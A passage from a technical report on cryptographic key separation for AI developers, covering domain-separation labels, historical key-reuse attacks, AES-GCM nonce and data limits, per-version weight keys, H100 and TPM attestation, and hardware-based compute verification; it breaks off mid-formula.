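In the combined scheme, the master key both signs and decrypts. To sign a message, the owner treats the message as a string, computes the private key for that string, and publishes that key as the signature. To encrypt a message, the sender addresses it to a fresh string, and the owner computes the private key for that string to decrypt it. Without further protection, an attacker could ask for a signature on the string to which a ciphertext is addressed and use that signature as the key to decrypt the ciphertext.

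The scheme prevents this by adding one bit to the front of every string, with one value for signing and the other for encryption. Every signature is then a private key for a string that nobody encrypts to.

The developer could also use labels to separate ordinary signatures made with one key. Suppose it signs its audit log and its lists of weight-file hashes with the same private key and no labels. Someone who can write to the log might enter text that is also a valid list of hashes for altered weight files. The logging system would sign it, and servers would accept the signature as the release team's approval. If the signer instead puts "weights" or "log" at the start of every message it signs, and servers reject any list without the "weights" label, they will reject the signed log entry.

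To prove that labels work, suppose an attacker sees any number of signed log entries and then produces a signature on a new weight list. The forged message starts with "weights" and every signed log entry starts with "log", so the key has never signed the forged message. The attacker has therefore broken the signature scheme itself, which the developer already assumes nobody can do. The proof needs no further assumption about how the two uses interact.

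The labels must be unambiguous. If one system uses the label "log" and another uses "log2", the first system's entry "2027" and the second system's entry "027" both become "log2027". Giving all labels the same length avoids this, as does putting each label's length in front of it. ML-DSA, one of NIST's quantum-resistant signature algorithms, has a built-in field for a label of up to 255 bytes and puts the length first. Every system that signs with the key must also add the right label, because a single old program that signs whatever it receives can produce signed messages with any label.

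The labels in a KDF do the same for keys. If the developer had derived the CBC key with the label "encrypt" and the MAC key with the label "authenticate", the attack on the weight files would have failed, even though both keys came from one secret.

AES-GCM does something similar within one algorithm, so it can safely encrypt and authenticate under a single key. It derives its authentication secret by encrypting a block of zeros. To encrypt data with a standard 12-byte nonce, it applies AES to blocks that end in a counter starting from 1. AES therefore never receives the same input for both purposes, although the protection depends on never repeating a nonce.

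Domain separation does nothing about theft or lifetimes, and a thief with the shared signing key can write either label.

In *Security in the Presence of Key Reuse* (2019), Patton and Shrimpton argued that the earlier definitions miss some attacks. A proof for one encryption scheme and one signature scheme assumes that programs use the key only through those two schemes. In practice, a program may expose a step inside a scheme, or two larger protocols may interact badly even if their underlying schemes are safe together. They therefore studied the interface through which programs use a key, such as a software library or a security chip, and asked whether one application stays secure when other, possibly hostile, applications use the same key through it.

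Sharing a key can be safe when its uses are separated by context. The interface ties each key operation to a context, much like a label, so that the results of an operation in one context don't help an attacker in another. Designers then don't have to know every other use of the key in advance. For the developer, this suggests having the key-management service add the labels, based on which system is calling it, rather than relying on the calling program, which could be careless or hostile and leave out a label or add the wrong one.

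### What happened in deployed systems

The four cases below concern phone calls, payment cards, stored files and email, but a developer could repeat each mistake with the keys that protect model weights, compute attestations and audit logs.

GSM, the second-generation mobile phone standard, let networks choose between several ciphers, including the weak A5/2, the stronger A5/1 and the later, better A5/3. For each session, the phone's SIM card computed a key from its own secret and a random number sent by the network. The choice of cipher was not an input to this calculation, so the same random number gave the same key for all of them.

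*Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication* (Barkan, Biham and Keller, 2003) showed that an attacker could find the key from a few dozen milliseconds of A5/2 traffic in under a second on a personal computer. The attack also exposed calls encrypted with the better ciphers. The attacker records a call and the random number the network sent at its start. Later, the attacker imitates a base station, sends the phone the same random number and tells it to use A5/2. The phone computes the same key and uses it with A5/2, so the attacker can recover the key and decrypt the recorded call.

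Barkan and colleagues noted that such attacks work even on networks that use "unbreakable" ciphers, as long as the phone also supports a weak one. Including the cipher's name in the key calculation would have given each cipher its own key. An AI developer would take a comparable risk if it used its current weight-encryption key with an outdated algorithm to encrypt an archive copy of its weights.

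The EMV standard for chip payment cards lets a card use one RSA key pair both to decrypt the PIN that a shop's terminal sends it and to sign transaction details. Unlike the simple RSA example, EMV uses padding, but *On the Joint Security of Encryption and Signature in EMV* (Degabriele, Lehmann and colleagues, 2011) still describes a theoretical attack that forges a signature on a message the attacker chooses.

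The attack uses the card as a "partial decryption oracle": the card's response shows whether the number it decrypted has the right format for a PIN, but doesn't reveal the number. The attacker takes the padded message that needs a signature, disguises it by multiplying it by rᵉ for many values of r, and submits each result as though it were an encrypted PIN. Each response narrows down the possible values of the message raised to the power d, until only the signature remains. Degabriele and colleagues showed how an attacker with a "wedge" device, which sits between the card and the terminal, might use the forgery to complete an offline purchase without knowing the PIN.

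They also studied the elliptic-curve algorithms that were likely to replace RSA in a future version of EMV, and proved that these are secure when one key pair is used for both jobs. The card industry could therefore change algorithms and keep its cost-saving design. The new algorithms needed their own proof, because neither the RSA result nor the strength of each algorithm alone shows that they can safely share a key pair.

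MEGA is a cloud storage company with more than 250 million users. Its software encrypts files on the user's device, so MEGA should be unable to read them. The software uses each user's master key to encrypt both the user's file keys and the user's RSA private key. It encrypts each 16-byte block of these keys separately and has no check to detect changes. MEGA's servers store the encrypted keys and send them back when the user logs in.

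Backendal, Haller and Paterson (2022), in *MEGA*, described five attacks that a malicious or hacked server could carry out. In one, the server alters the encrypted RSA key and watches how the user's software responds. After 512 logins, it can work out the RSA private key, and Ryan and Heninger later reduced this to six logins. The server can then copy an encrypted file key over part of the encrypted RSA key. The user's software decrypts the file key there because both keys are encrypted under the same master key, and its next response lets the server calculate the file key. Together, the attacks completely broke the secrecy of users' files, and Backendal and colleagues also found ways to damage the files' integrity.

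MEGA responded by adding simple checks on the RSA keys but kept the shared master key. Researchers then found that the checks leaked information, and used it to recover a user's RSA private key with only slightly more effort than the original attack needed.

Of the four designs, MEGA's is the closest to a model developer's. A developer's key-management service might use one key to wrap both weight-encryption keys and private signing keys. An intruder who can edit the stored, wrapped keys could then swap one kind for the other and make a program load the wrong kind. Using a separate wrapping key for each kind prevents this swap. Authenticated encryption also prevents it if the encryption covers the wrapped key's purpose as well as the key, and the program checks that purpose before using the key.

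Microsoft had separate keys for consumer and business accounts, but in the Storm-0558 attack its software accepted a consumer key for business accounts. TechTarget's *How Storm-0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* reports that the attack affected about 25 organisations, including US federal agencies.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the validation failure to 2018, when the company began publishing consumer and business keys from a single address for applications that served both kinds of customer. Microsoft gave its developers a software library that checked whether a signature was mathematically valid, but not whether the key had authority over the type of account named in the token. When the email team switched to the shared address in 2022, its developers assumed that the library did both checks and didn't add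 the missing one, which had the same effect as using one key for both consumer and business accounts.

How the hackers got the key is less certain. In September 2023, Microsoft said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved after a failure in April 2021. In March 2024, it said it had not found a crash dump containing the key, but still thought the key had left its secure environment through operational errors.

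Microsoft invalidated the stolen key and released updated token-validation libraries for customers to install. The updated libraries check a key's scope automatically, so key separation no longer depends on each application's developers remembering to add that check.

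## How much data, and which data, may one weight-encryption key protect?

A weight-encryption key can fail even if the developer uses it only to encrypt weights. The developer might use it in two different modes, encrypt two versions of the model with the same nonce, or encrypt too much data with it. The international standard for modes of operation, ISO/IEC 10116, addresses only some of these problems.

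### What ISO/IEC 10116 covers

*Modes of operation for an n-bit block cipher* (2017), the current edition of ISO/IEC 10116, specifies five ways to encrypt data with a block cipher such as AES: electronic codebook (ECB), cipher block chaining (CBC), cipher feedback (CFB), output feedback (OFB) and counter mode (CTR). A 2021 amendment added a sixth.

These modes protect only confidentiality, so a developer that used one of them alone would have no protection against altered weights. ISO/IEC 9797-1 covers MACs built from block ciphers, and ISO/IEC 19772 covers authenticated encryption. Most of the modes also don't hide the length of a message, so anyone who sees 2 TB of encrypted weights and guesses two bytes per weight can work out that the model has a trillion parameters.

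Several of the modes need a starting value, such as C₀ in CBC. The standard includes recommendations for choosing such parameters, and its Annex B has security guidance for each mode. The annex is informative, meaning it sets no requirements.

The ISO/IEC 11770 series, not ISO/IEC 10116, covers key management. In the conference talk *About the Key Separation Principle*, Gligoroski (2008) quoted the edition of ISO/IEC 10116 then in force as excluding the management and distribution of keys and starting values from its scope. Gligoroski also objected that the standard's examples use the same encryption key for different modes. Sharing a key makes the examples easier to compare, but a programmer who copied them would be making a mistake. SP 800-57, or NIST's standard for the mode in use, is a better authority for developers to cite on key separation.

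### One key in several modes

Cryptographers have long advised using a different key for each algorithm and each mode. *On the importance of the key separation principle* (Gligoroski, Andova and Knapskog, 2008) calls this advice "cryptographic folklore wisdom" and shows what can happen when someone uses one key for both CBC and OFB.

OFB never feeds the data itself into AES. It encrypts the starting value S, then encrypts the result, and so on:

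O₁ = E(K, S), Oᵢ = E(K, Oᵢ₋₁)

In OFB mode, the sender XORs the data with the keystream O₁, O₂ and so on, so each ciphertext block is Pᵢ ⊕ Oᵢ. If someone encrypts a file of zeros in CBC mode with the same key K and starting value S, XORing each zero block with the previous ciphertext block leaves that ciphertext block unchanged. The CBC ciphertext is therefore E(K, S), E(K, E(K, S)) and so on, which is the OFB keystream. XORing the two ciphertexts gives the original data.

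The attacker therefore needs the OFB ciphertext and a way to have data of their choice encrypted in CBC under the same key and starting value. With these, they can recover the complete plaintext without learning the key. Gligoroski demonstrated this with a 4 MiB file of zeros and a few commands in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography program. To recover one of the developer's 5 GB weight files, the attacker would need to have 5 GB of zeros encrypted. This would be possible if, for example, the developer ran an internal encryption service that accepted files from any team and let the caller choose the mode and starting value.

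Using different starting values doesn't always help. If the service returns each ciphertext block before it receives the next plaintext block, the attacker can send any first block, receive C₁, and send C₁ ⊕ S as the second. The service then computes E(K, S), and the attacker can get the rest of the keystream by sending blocks of zeros. The same method gives the attacker the AES encryption of any block they choose, including the counter blocks of CTR mode. Gligoroski and colleagues found that mixing CBC and CTR under one key also seriously weakens the encryption.

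Under NIST's standard for AES-GCM, SP 800-38D, the key "shall be used exclusively for GCM with the chosen block cipher" (Dworkin, 2007, *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*). GCM's authentication depends on a secret H, which is the encryption of a block of zeros, so an attacker who could get a block of zeros encrypted under the same key in another mode could forge tags. The standard also rules out publishing H as a check value, a short code for confirming that two systems hold the same key. The danger is realistic because some systems compute their check values by encrypting a block of zeros.

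### What two versions of a model reveal

AES-GCM encrypts data with a form of counter mode. For each block of data, the sender joins a 12-byte nonce N to a 4-byte block number i, encrypts the result with AES, and combines the output with the data:

Sᵢ = E(K, N‖i)

Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ Sᵢ

A server with the key computes the same keystream block Sᵢ and applies ⊕ again to recover Pᵢ. The keystream depends only on the key, the nonce and the block number. If the developer encrypts version 2 of its model with the same key and nonces as version 1, both versions get the same keystream. Anyone with the two ciphertexts can then cancel it:

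Cᵢ ⊕ C′ᵢ = (Pᵢ ⊕ Sᵢ) ⊕ (P′ᵢ ⊕ Sᵢ) = Pᵢ ⊕ P′ᵢ

For example, suppose that fine-tuning changes one weight from 0.5 to 0.50390625. In BF16, a common two-byte format, these numbers differ only in the last bit:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.50390625 |
| Weight in BF16 | 0011111100000000 | 0011111100000001 |
| Keystream | 1010011111000100 | 1010011111000100 |
| Ciphertext | 1001100011000100 | 1001100011000101 |

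An intruder who compares the ciphertexts learns that only the last bit of this weight changed. They don't learn that the weight was 0.5, because many other pairs of weights differ in the same way.

Across a whole model, these differences show which weights the developer changed. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with three models fine-tuned from it and found that most weights had changed very little or not at all. Models from the separately trained Mistral family differed far more from Llama, despite having almost the same architecture.

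Wang and colleagues use "bit distance", the average number of bits that differ per weight, to measure how closely two models are related. An intruder could calculate it from the two ciphertexts alone, because the shared keystream cancels, and so tell whether version 2 was a fine-tuned copy of version 1 or a newly trained model. The developer may want to keep that secret.

The damage is much worse if the intruder already has version 1. This could happen if the developer fine-tuned a public model and encrypted both the original and the result, or published version 1 after retiring it. The intruder can then compute P′ᵢ = Cᵢ ⊕ C′ᵢ ⊕ Pᵢ for every block and recover an exact copy of version 2 without the key.

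Repeating a nonce in AES-GCM also breaks its protection against changes. GCM computes each tag by combining a hash of the ciphertext, computed with H, with an AES output that depends only on the key and nonce. When two messages share a nonce, that output cancels from their tags and leaves an equation in which H is the only unknown. Dworkin warns that an attacker can probably find H this way and then forge valid tags. An attacker who also knows the weights in one of the messages can forge a ciphertext that the server decrypts to weights of the attacker's choice. Dworkin considers unique nonces almost as important as keeping the key secret.

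It is easy to reuse a nonce by mistake. A simple program might split a model into chunks and use the chunk number as the nonce, starting from zero for every version. Dworkin describes a safer 12-byte nonce, with a fixed field that identifies the device or context and an invocation field that counts calls. Using the suggested field sizes, the developer could put a version number in the first 4 bytes and a chunk number in the other 8.

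A new key for each version also prevents key-nonce pairs from repeating between versions, but not within one. If the developer corrects a weight file after a failed upload and restarts the program, it may encrypt two different chunks under the same key and nonce. Each run that encrypts changed data therefore needs its own key or its own value in the nonce's fixed field.

### Counters based on memory addresses

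The edge-device design *Tessera* shows how much the choice of counter matters. In many edge devices, the CPU and the AI processor share memory. In a test on an NVIDIA Jetson board, an attacker with administrator access copied all the weights of three small models from that memory. *Tessera* keeps the weights encrypted in the shared memory and decrypts them in 64-byte lines on their way to the AI processor.

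The AI processor doesn't read the lines in order, so the decryption hardware builds each counter from a 96-bit nonce for the model and a 32-bit line number, which it calculates from the line's physical address. If every line used the same counter, a line of zeros would appear in memory as the keystream itself. An attacker could XOR it with any other encrypted line to read that line's weights. This is a risk because some models contain long runs of zeros.

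The counters also stop an attacker from moving encrypted lines, since a line decrypts correctly only at its own address. But the developer must then know where in physical memory the device will load the weights, or the device must re-encrypt them for the addresses it uses. The design doesn't specify how this would work.

It also does not specify how to encrypt a whole line. AES produces 16 bytes from each counter, so a 64-byte line needs four counters, but the formula gives only one. Adding 1, 2 and 3 to it would reuse the counters of the next three lines. Numbering every 16-byte block instead would be safe, but one nonce could then cover at most 64 GiB, rather than the stated 256 GiB. The 2 TB model in the running example would need 30 nonces instead of eight.

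*Tessera* gives each model its own key and nonce but doesn't discuss updates. If the developer keeps the old key and nonce and loads version 2 at the same addresses, every line gets the same keystream as the line it replaces. Anyone who copied the memory before and after the update could then compare the two versions weight by weight. Treating version 2 as a new model avoids this because it gets a new key.

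The design also has no integrity check, which its author, Animan Naskar, calls "a security-critical gap". In counter mode, flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips only the matching bit of the weights, so an attacker can reverse a weight's sign without changing the weights around it. Naskar suggests adding MACs, with a separate authentication key derived from the model key, and a tree of hashes whose top value stays inside the secure part of the chip. He leaves the details for future work, and nobody has built the chip yet.

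Each device also has an RSA key pair that *Tessera* calls its identity key. Despite the name, the only use described for the private key is decrypting the model keys that developers send to the device. Using it to sign attestations as well would give it a second purpose.

### How much can one AES-GCM key encrypt?

AES-GCM limits both the size of each message and the number of messages. Dworkin allows at most 2³⁹ − 256 bits of plaintext (32 bytes less than 64 GiB) in one call to the encryption function, because GCM's 32-bit block counter would repeat beyond that. The developer therefore needs at least 30 calls to encrypt 2 TB.

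In practice, the chunks would probably be smaller than 64 GiB. A server shouldn't use decrypted weights until it has checked their tag, and holding back 64 GiB at a time is awkward. An attacker's chance of forging a GCM tag also grows with the length of the message. Dworkin estimates that one known attack succeeds with a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁶ for a 64 GiB message with a full-length tag. For a 64 MiB message, the probability falls to about 2⁻¹⁰⁶.

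With 64 MiB chunks, encrypting one copy of the model takes 29,803 GCM calls. Each chunk has its own tag, so an intruder in the provider's storage could swap two chunks, along with their nonces and tags, and both would still pass authentication. GCM can also authenticate data without encrypting it, and the developer should use this for the model's name, the version and the chunk number. A server that expects chunk 12 will then reject chunk 13.

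If the developer chooses each nonce at random, Dworkin limits a key to 2³² calls, to keep the chance of a repeated nonce to no more than 2⁻³², or about one in four billion. At 29,803 calls per copy, one key can encrypt 144,111 copies. The limit doesn't apply to 12-byte nonces built from a fixed field and a counter, because these cannot repeat if the program works correctly. Günther, Thomson and Wood (2026) strongly encourage using counters in their draft guide to authenticated encryption, *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*.

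A stricter limit comes from the total amount of data. Under one key, AES never gives the same output for two different inputs, whereas truly random blocks would occasionally repeat. With enough ciphertext, an attacker who knew or guessed some of the data could notice that repeats were missing. Günther and colleagues give an upper bound on the chance of telling AES-GCM ciphertext from random data this way:

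(s + q + 1)² / 2¹²⁹

Here s is the total number of 16-byte blocks and q is the number of calls. One copy of the model has 125 billion blocks, which gives a bound of about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷, or one in 44 quadrillion. Because of the square, encrypting ten copies under the same key raises the bound a hundredfold.

| Limit on one key | Copies of the 2 TB model |
|---|---|
| Distinguishing chance of at most 2⁻⁵⁰, an example target from Günther and colleagues | 6 |
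| Distinguishing chance of at most 2⁻³² | 3,184 |
| 2³² calls with random nonces and 64 MiB chunks | 144,111 |
| 2⁶⁴ blocks in total, which Dworkin calls reasonable for most applications | About 148 million |

The last two limits are much looser than the first two. The bound is about one in two million at 144,111 copies and reaches one half at 2⁶⁴ blocks, where the proof no longer offers useful assurance. Passing one of these limits would not suddenly expose the weights, because telling ciphertext from random data is much easier than decrypting it, and the missing repeats reveal very little about any particular weight. The developer is far more likely to lose its weights through a repeated nonce or a stolen key.

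NIST is revising SP 800-38D but has not yet published a draft, so the 2007 limits still apply. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reports that participants at two workshops saw the limit of 2³² random nonces as a significant problem. That limit affects systems that encrypt huge numbers of messages much more than a developer that encrypts a few large models. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider version of GCM, with 32-byte blocks and perhaps 2⁶⁴ calls per key. NIST also plans to remove tags shorter than 96 bits from ordinary GCM, which would not affect a developer using full 128-bit tags.

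### Changing the key partway through

The 2021 amendment to ISO/IEC 10116, *CTR-ACPKM mode of operation*, offers another way to encrypt more data. It defines a key's lifetime as the most data that a mode can process with that key without losing a proven security property, whereas a cryptoperiod is a length of time.

CTR-ACPKM works like counter mode, except that it changes the key during each message. It divides the message into sections of a chosen size, encrypts the first with the original key, and computes the key for each later section from the previous section's key. Every message starts with the same original key, so two messages with the same starting value would still share a keystream.

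CTR-ACPKM has its own message size limit, which depends on how many bits of each block serve as the counter. With AES, full 16-byte blocks and a 32-bit counter, a message can be up to 32 GiB long. Each of the developer's 5 GB files would fit in one message, but the whole model would not. Like the other modes in the standard, CTR-ACPKM doesn't detect altered data.

It also does little to limit the damage from theft. Anyone who steals the original key can compute all the later ones. A thief who gets only the key for section 10 can decrypt that section and every later section of the same message. *Re-keying Mechanisms for Symmetric Keys* (Smyshlyaev, 2018) describes an alternative called parallel external re-keying. The sender uses a KDF to derive each data key directly from a master key, so one stolen data key does not reveal the others.

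Changing keys often may matter more on rented servers than the GCM calculation suggests. An attacker near a machine can sometimes learn about a key from side channels, such as the machine's power use or radio emissions while it encrypts or decrypts. According to Smyshlyaev, side channels usually impose the tightest limit on how much data a key should process. In one example, he assumes limits of 128 MB for side channels and 1 TB for the encryption mode itself. If the 128 MB limit applied to the developer's servers, 2 TB of weights would need 15,625 keys. A server also decrypts the weights again each time it reloads the model, which gives an attacker more measurements of the same keys.

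### One key per model, version, shard or customer?

Using a separate key for each version of the weights adds almost no overhead, because the developer has to encrypt a new version anyway and a new key takes only 32 bytes to store. Separate keys limit the effects of a nonce mistake to one version and let the developer give a server access to version 1 without version 2.

Using a separate key for each shard, or part of a model, also adds little overhead. In *CryptoTensors*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model file format that encrypts each tensor, or array of weights, separately and manages the keys automatically. A program can still load part of a model without decrypting the rest.

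In the running example, the developer could arrange its 400 files so that each of the two servers needs only 200. If each server received keys only for its own files, an intruder who took over one server would get 1 TB of weights instead of 2 TB. Separate file keys would also reduce an attacker's chance of distinguishing the encrypted weights from random data. The bound on that chance for a set of independent keys is at most the sum of the bounds for each key, or about 2⁻⁶⁴ for 400 file keys. Günther and colleagues note that the target for a single key in TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, is less than 2⁻⁶⁰. One key for all 2 TB would miss that target, with a bound of about 2⁻⁵⁵.

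Separate keys for each customer can require much more storage, because each customer needs a separately encrypted copy. If 100 customers each have their own fine-tuned version of the model, the copies take up 200 TB. Storage systems can save space by keeping only the differences between related models. Wang and colleagues did this and removed duplicate tensors, which cut the storage for 1,742 unencrypted models by 49.5%. But properly encrypted versions look unrelated, so the developer has to find the differences before encrypting the files.

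A developer could store the original model once, along with a delta for each customer, which is the difference between that customer's weights and the original's. *D-QRELO* (2026) describes a way to compress such deltas with some loss of precision. If the original took up 2 TB and each delta a twentieth of that, the original and 100 deltas would need 12 TB. The developer could encrypt the original under one key and each delta under a different customer's key. The developer would have to protect the deltas as carefully as full models, because anyone with the original and a compressed delta could rebuild a close approximation of that customer's model.

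Replacing the key on an existing copy means decrypting and re-encrypting all 2 TB. In tests for *Tessera*, an Intel laptop processor took 4.2 nanoseconds to produce 64 bytes of AES keystream, or about 15 GB per second. At that rate, decrypting and re-encrypting the model would take less than five minutes, not counting the tags. Moving the data would probably take longer. Over a storage connection of 1 GB per second, reading the model would take 33 minutes, and writing it back would take another 33 if the developer couldn't do both at once. Reading 100 full copies over the same connection would take more than two days.

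The developer could sensibly generate a new random secret for each version of the model at each cloud provider, and for each customer's own version. A KDF could then derive a key for each of the 400 files from this secret, using the file's number as the label. Each file key would encrypt only 75 chunks, so a chunk counter could supply the nonces, as long as the developer generated a new secret before re-encrypting a changed file. To give a server only half the model, the developer would send it 200 file keys but not the secret.

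## What may a key that signs compute attestations be used for?

The developer's key-management service sends file keys only to servers that pass an attestation check, which verifies a signature made with a GPU's attestation key. If that key signs a false statement, the service may send the file keys to the wrong machine. Governments and researchers now want AI chips to attest to other things, such as how much computing they have done and where they are. A chip could sign all of these statements with one key, but the statements have different audiences and stay useful for different lengths of time, and different people would gain from forging them.

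### How an H100 proves what it is running

Gu and colleagues traced the process on NVIDIA's H100:

1. The GPU starts from code that nobody can change and authenticates the next stage of firmware. Only then does it derive its attestation key and certify it with the device identity key.
2. A verifier running in the CPU's TEE collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies those for its attestation key and device identity key, and NVIDIA's driver supplies the other three, ending with NVIDIA's root certificate. An attacker might have altered the driver, so the verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate.
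3. The verifier checks the signatures in the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
4. The verifier requests the attestation report and checks its signature with the public attestation key. Besides its 64 measurement records, the report identifies the driver and firmware versions.
5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, checks the signature on them and compares them with the records. If any record doesn't match, the GPU fails.

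The reference values have their own certificate chain, so a thief with a GPU's attestation key could not change them. The thief wouldn't need to, because a false report could contain the right values.

A GPU gets a new attestation key whenever its measured firmware changes, but it keeps the same device identity key for its lifetime.

### The 44 session keys

Data is encrypted with the 44 session keys, not the attestation key. The GPU and the driver in the CPU's TEE use SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices, to negotiate the master secret from which the session keys are derived. Gu and colleagues listed the keys by the part of the GPU that uses them. These parts include the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU, and SEC2, the security processor.

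| Part of the GPU | What the keys protect | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands and replies, with one key for each direction | 2 |
| GSP | Memory transfers, with one key for each direction | 2 |
| GSP | Reports of memory faults, with one key for each of two kinds | 2 |
| SEC2 | Work from user programs, with one key for encryption and one for MACs | 2 |
| SEC2 | Work from the operating system's kernel, with the same split | 2 |
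| SEC2 | Commands to erase memory, with the same split | 2 |
| Eight copy engines | Bulk data, with a key for each engine, direction and privilege level (user or kernel) | 32 |

NVIDIA recently added a dedicated pair of keys for the commands that erase memory. An earlier driver authenticated those commands with the key that the kernel used for its other work on SEC2. The encryption key in the new pair was still unused when Gu and colleagues examined the driver.

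Software sends work to a copy engine through channels, and all channels with the same engine, direction and privilege level share a key. For instance, the driver that manages memory shared between the CPU and GPU sets up 32 channels, but there are only eight engines. To keep the channels separate, each one has its own initialization vectors (the nonces for AES) and increments them after every use.

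Sharing one key between channels is a reasonable way to use fewer keys, but it makes the nonces as important as the keys, because two channels that used the same nonce under that key would share a keystream.

SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, so no key protects the messages it sends to tell the driver that a task is finished. An attacker who controls the host could alter the message confirming that SEC2 has erased some memory.

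Much of this account is a reconstruction. The GPU's firmware is closed, so Gu and colleagues inferred what each processor does from its traffic with NVIDIA's software and from NVIDIA's patents. Even the processor that performs attestation is uncertain. It is SEC2 according to NVIDIA's patents, but a different processor according to an NVIDIA conference talk. CUDA, the software that programs use to run work on the GPU, is also closed, so Gu and colleagues could see which session keys it collected but not exactly how it used them.

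They also tested only one GPU at a time. Asad and Grunseid later ran models across eight B200s with encrypted links between the GPUs, but they measured speed and assumed the security. Those links need keys that aren't among the H100's 44. Gu and colleagues expect each pair of GPUs to need its own, and an eight-GPU server has 28 pairs.

### Why must the hardware write what it signs?

Suppose the cloud provider's monitoring software could have a GPU sign log entries with its attestation key. An intruder who controlled that software could submit an "entry" combining 64 measurement records from a healthy GPU with the nonce the key-management service had just issued. The GPU would sign it, and the service would accept it as an attestation report because the nonce would be fresh and the signature genuine.

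An attestation key should sign only statements that the hardware generates from its own measurements. Outsiders cannot fully check whether the H100 enforces this, because the firmware that writes and signs its reports is closed-source.

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security processor, found in most PCs and servers, that stores keys and records which software the machine has started. Under the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the public industry specification for TPMs, an attestation key is a restricted signing key, which means it can sign only a hash that the TPM itself has computed. If the hash were computed elsewhere, the TPM could not check what message it came from.

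That restriction is not enough on its own, because a TPM will also hash messages for outside software. Every statement that the TPM composes therefore starts with the same four bytes, FF 54 43 47. When outside software submits a message for hashing, the TPM issues a ticket for the hash only if the message doesn't start with those bytes. The attestation key will sign the hash only if there is a ticket for it.

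The chip thus enforces domain separation, so an attestation key can also safely sign ordinary messages if the verifier checks for the four bytes. A verifier that skips this check might accept an ordinary signed message as a report.

Each TPM also has an endorsement key, which identifies it much as the device identity key identifies a GPU. An endorsement key normally only decrypts, so it cannot sign a certificate for an attestation key. Instead, a certification authority encrypts a challenge that only the endorsement key can decrypt, and ties it to one attestation key. The TPM reveals the challenge only if it holds both keys, and the authority then issues the certificate.

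TPMs use almost the same kind of encryption for challenges as for importing keys. To prevent confusion between the two, the TPM includes the label "IDENTITY" when it derives the keys that protect a challenge.

This indirect process helps protect privacy. An endorsement key is unique to one TPM, so anyone who saw it used in many places could combine the records and trace the machine's activity. With the challenge, the authority can certify that an attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM without telling verifiers which one. The specification also encourages separate signing keys for separate domains. On an H100, by contrast, the verifier receives a certificate that identifies the individual GPU.

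The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile for TPM Family 2.0 Level 0* (2024) added templates for endorsement keys that sign, so not every endorsement key is limited to decryption.

An attestation can still include some outside data, such as a nonce or a public key, as long as the hardware puts it in a fixed field. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a system for confidential computing on server clusters in which software inside a TEE generates its own key pair, and the attestation report authenticates the public key. Users can then rely on connections made with that key pair, although the attestation key never signs their traffic. The developer could use the same method to sign data that the hardware doesn't measure.

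### Eligibility to receive weights

The simplest claim in a compute attestation is that a machine is fit to receive model weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security controls for AI systems, has AI chips prove their identity and show that they are running authorised firmware before anyone sends them sensitive data.

A GPU's report isn't enough for this, because it covers the GPU's firmware and settings but not the program using the GPU. In *C8s*, the CPU measures the software in the TEE, and a verification service checks the CPU's and GPU's evidence together before releasing any keys. The claim has to be true only when the service makes its decision, and the nonce shows that the evidence is fresh.

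### How much computing, and what kind?

Regulators might want to know whether a company has trained a model above some legal threshold. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of claim that a chip could help support. Compute accounting measures how much work the chip has done. Workload classification separates AI from other work, or training from deployment. Detailed verification covers properties of the model or its training data, such as whether the data includes high-risk content.

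A snapshot of the firmware is not enough to support these claims. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the operator declares whether each job is training or inference, and which parts of memory will hold the weights and data. The hardware then helps produce a certificate for the job.

An operator's declaration about a job comes from outside the chip, so a signature shows only that someone made the declaration. If a chip signed "this job is inference" as though it had checked, an inspector could easily trust the statement too much. The certificate should therefore record the declaration and the hardware's measurements in separate fields. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a secure processor could test a declaration by comparing it with the contents of the chip's memory.

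An operator might also delete the certificate for a forbidden job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how compute accounting could reveal this. The operator provides receipts for all its jobs, and the inspector checks that they add up to the full capacity of its data centres. For example, the developer's sixteen GPUs provide 11,520 GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If receipts for inference cover 11,400 of them, only 120 are left for anything else. If the developer deleted a receipt, the number of unexplained GPU-hours would grow.

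This works only if the inspector knows about every chip and the receipts are accurate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes an attack in which an operator mixes compliant chips with malicious ones that exchange data without logging it. A malicious CPU could also send a compliant chip instructions that are never logged.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review of such proposals, concluded that workload attestation needed more research before regulators could rely on it. Its main concern was that confidential computing did not support several GPUs working together. That is out of date for a single server, since Asad and Grunseid trained models on eight B200s in confidential mode, which reduced speed by 10 to 13%. They did not test training across multiple servers, which the largest training runs require because they use thousands of GPUs.

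Evidence of compute use could also come from sources other than chip keys. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting it from the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that the parties don't have to trust the same chips.

### Where is the chip?

*5G CATS* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's attestation covers a chip's firmware and whether confidential computing is on, but not the chip's location. Location matters because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and smugglers resell them.

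Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a check based on delay. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply means that the chip is nearby. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) gives the greatest possible distance as

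r = ½ρκc

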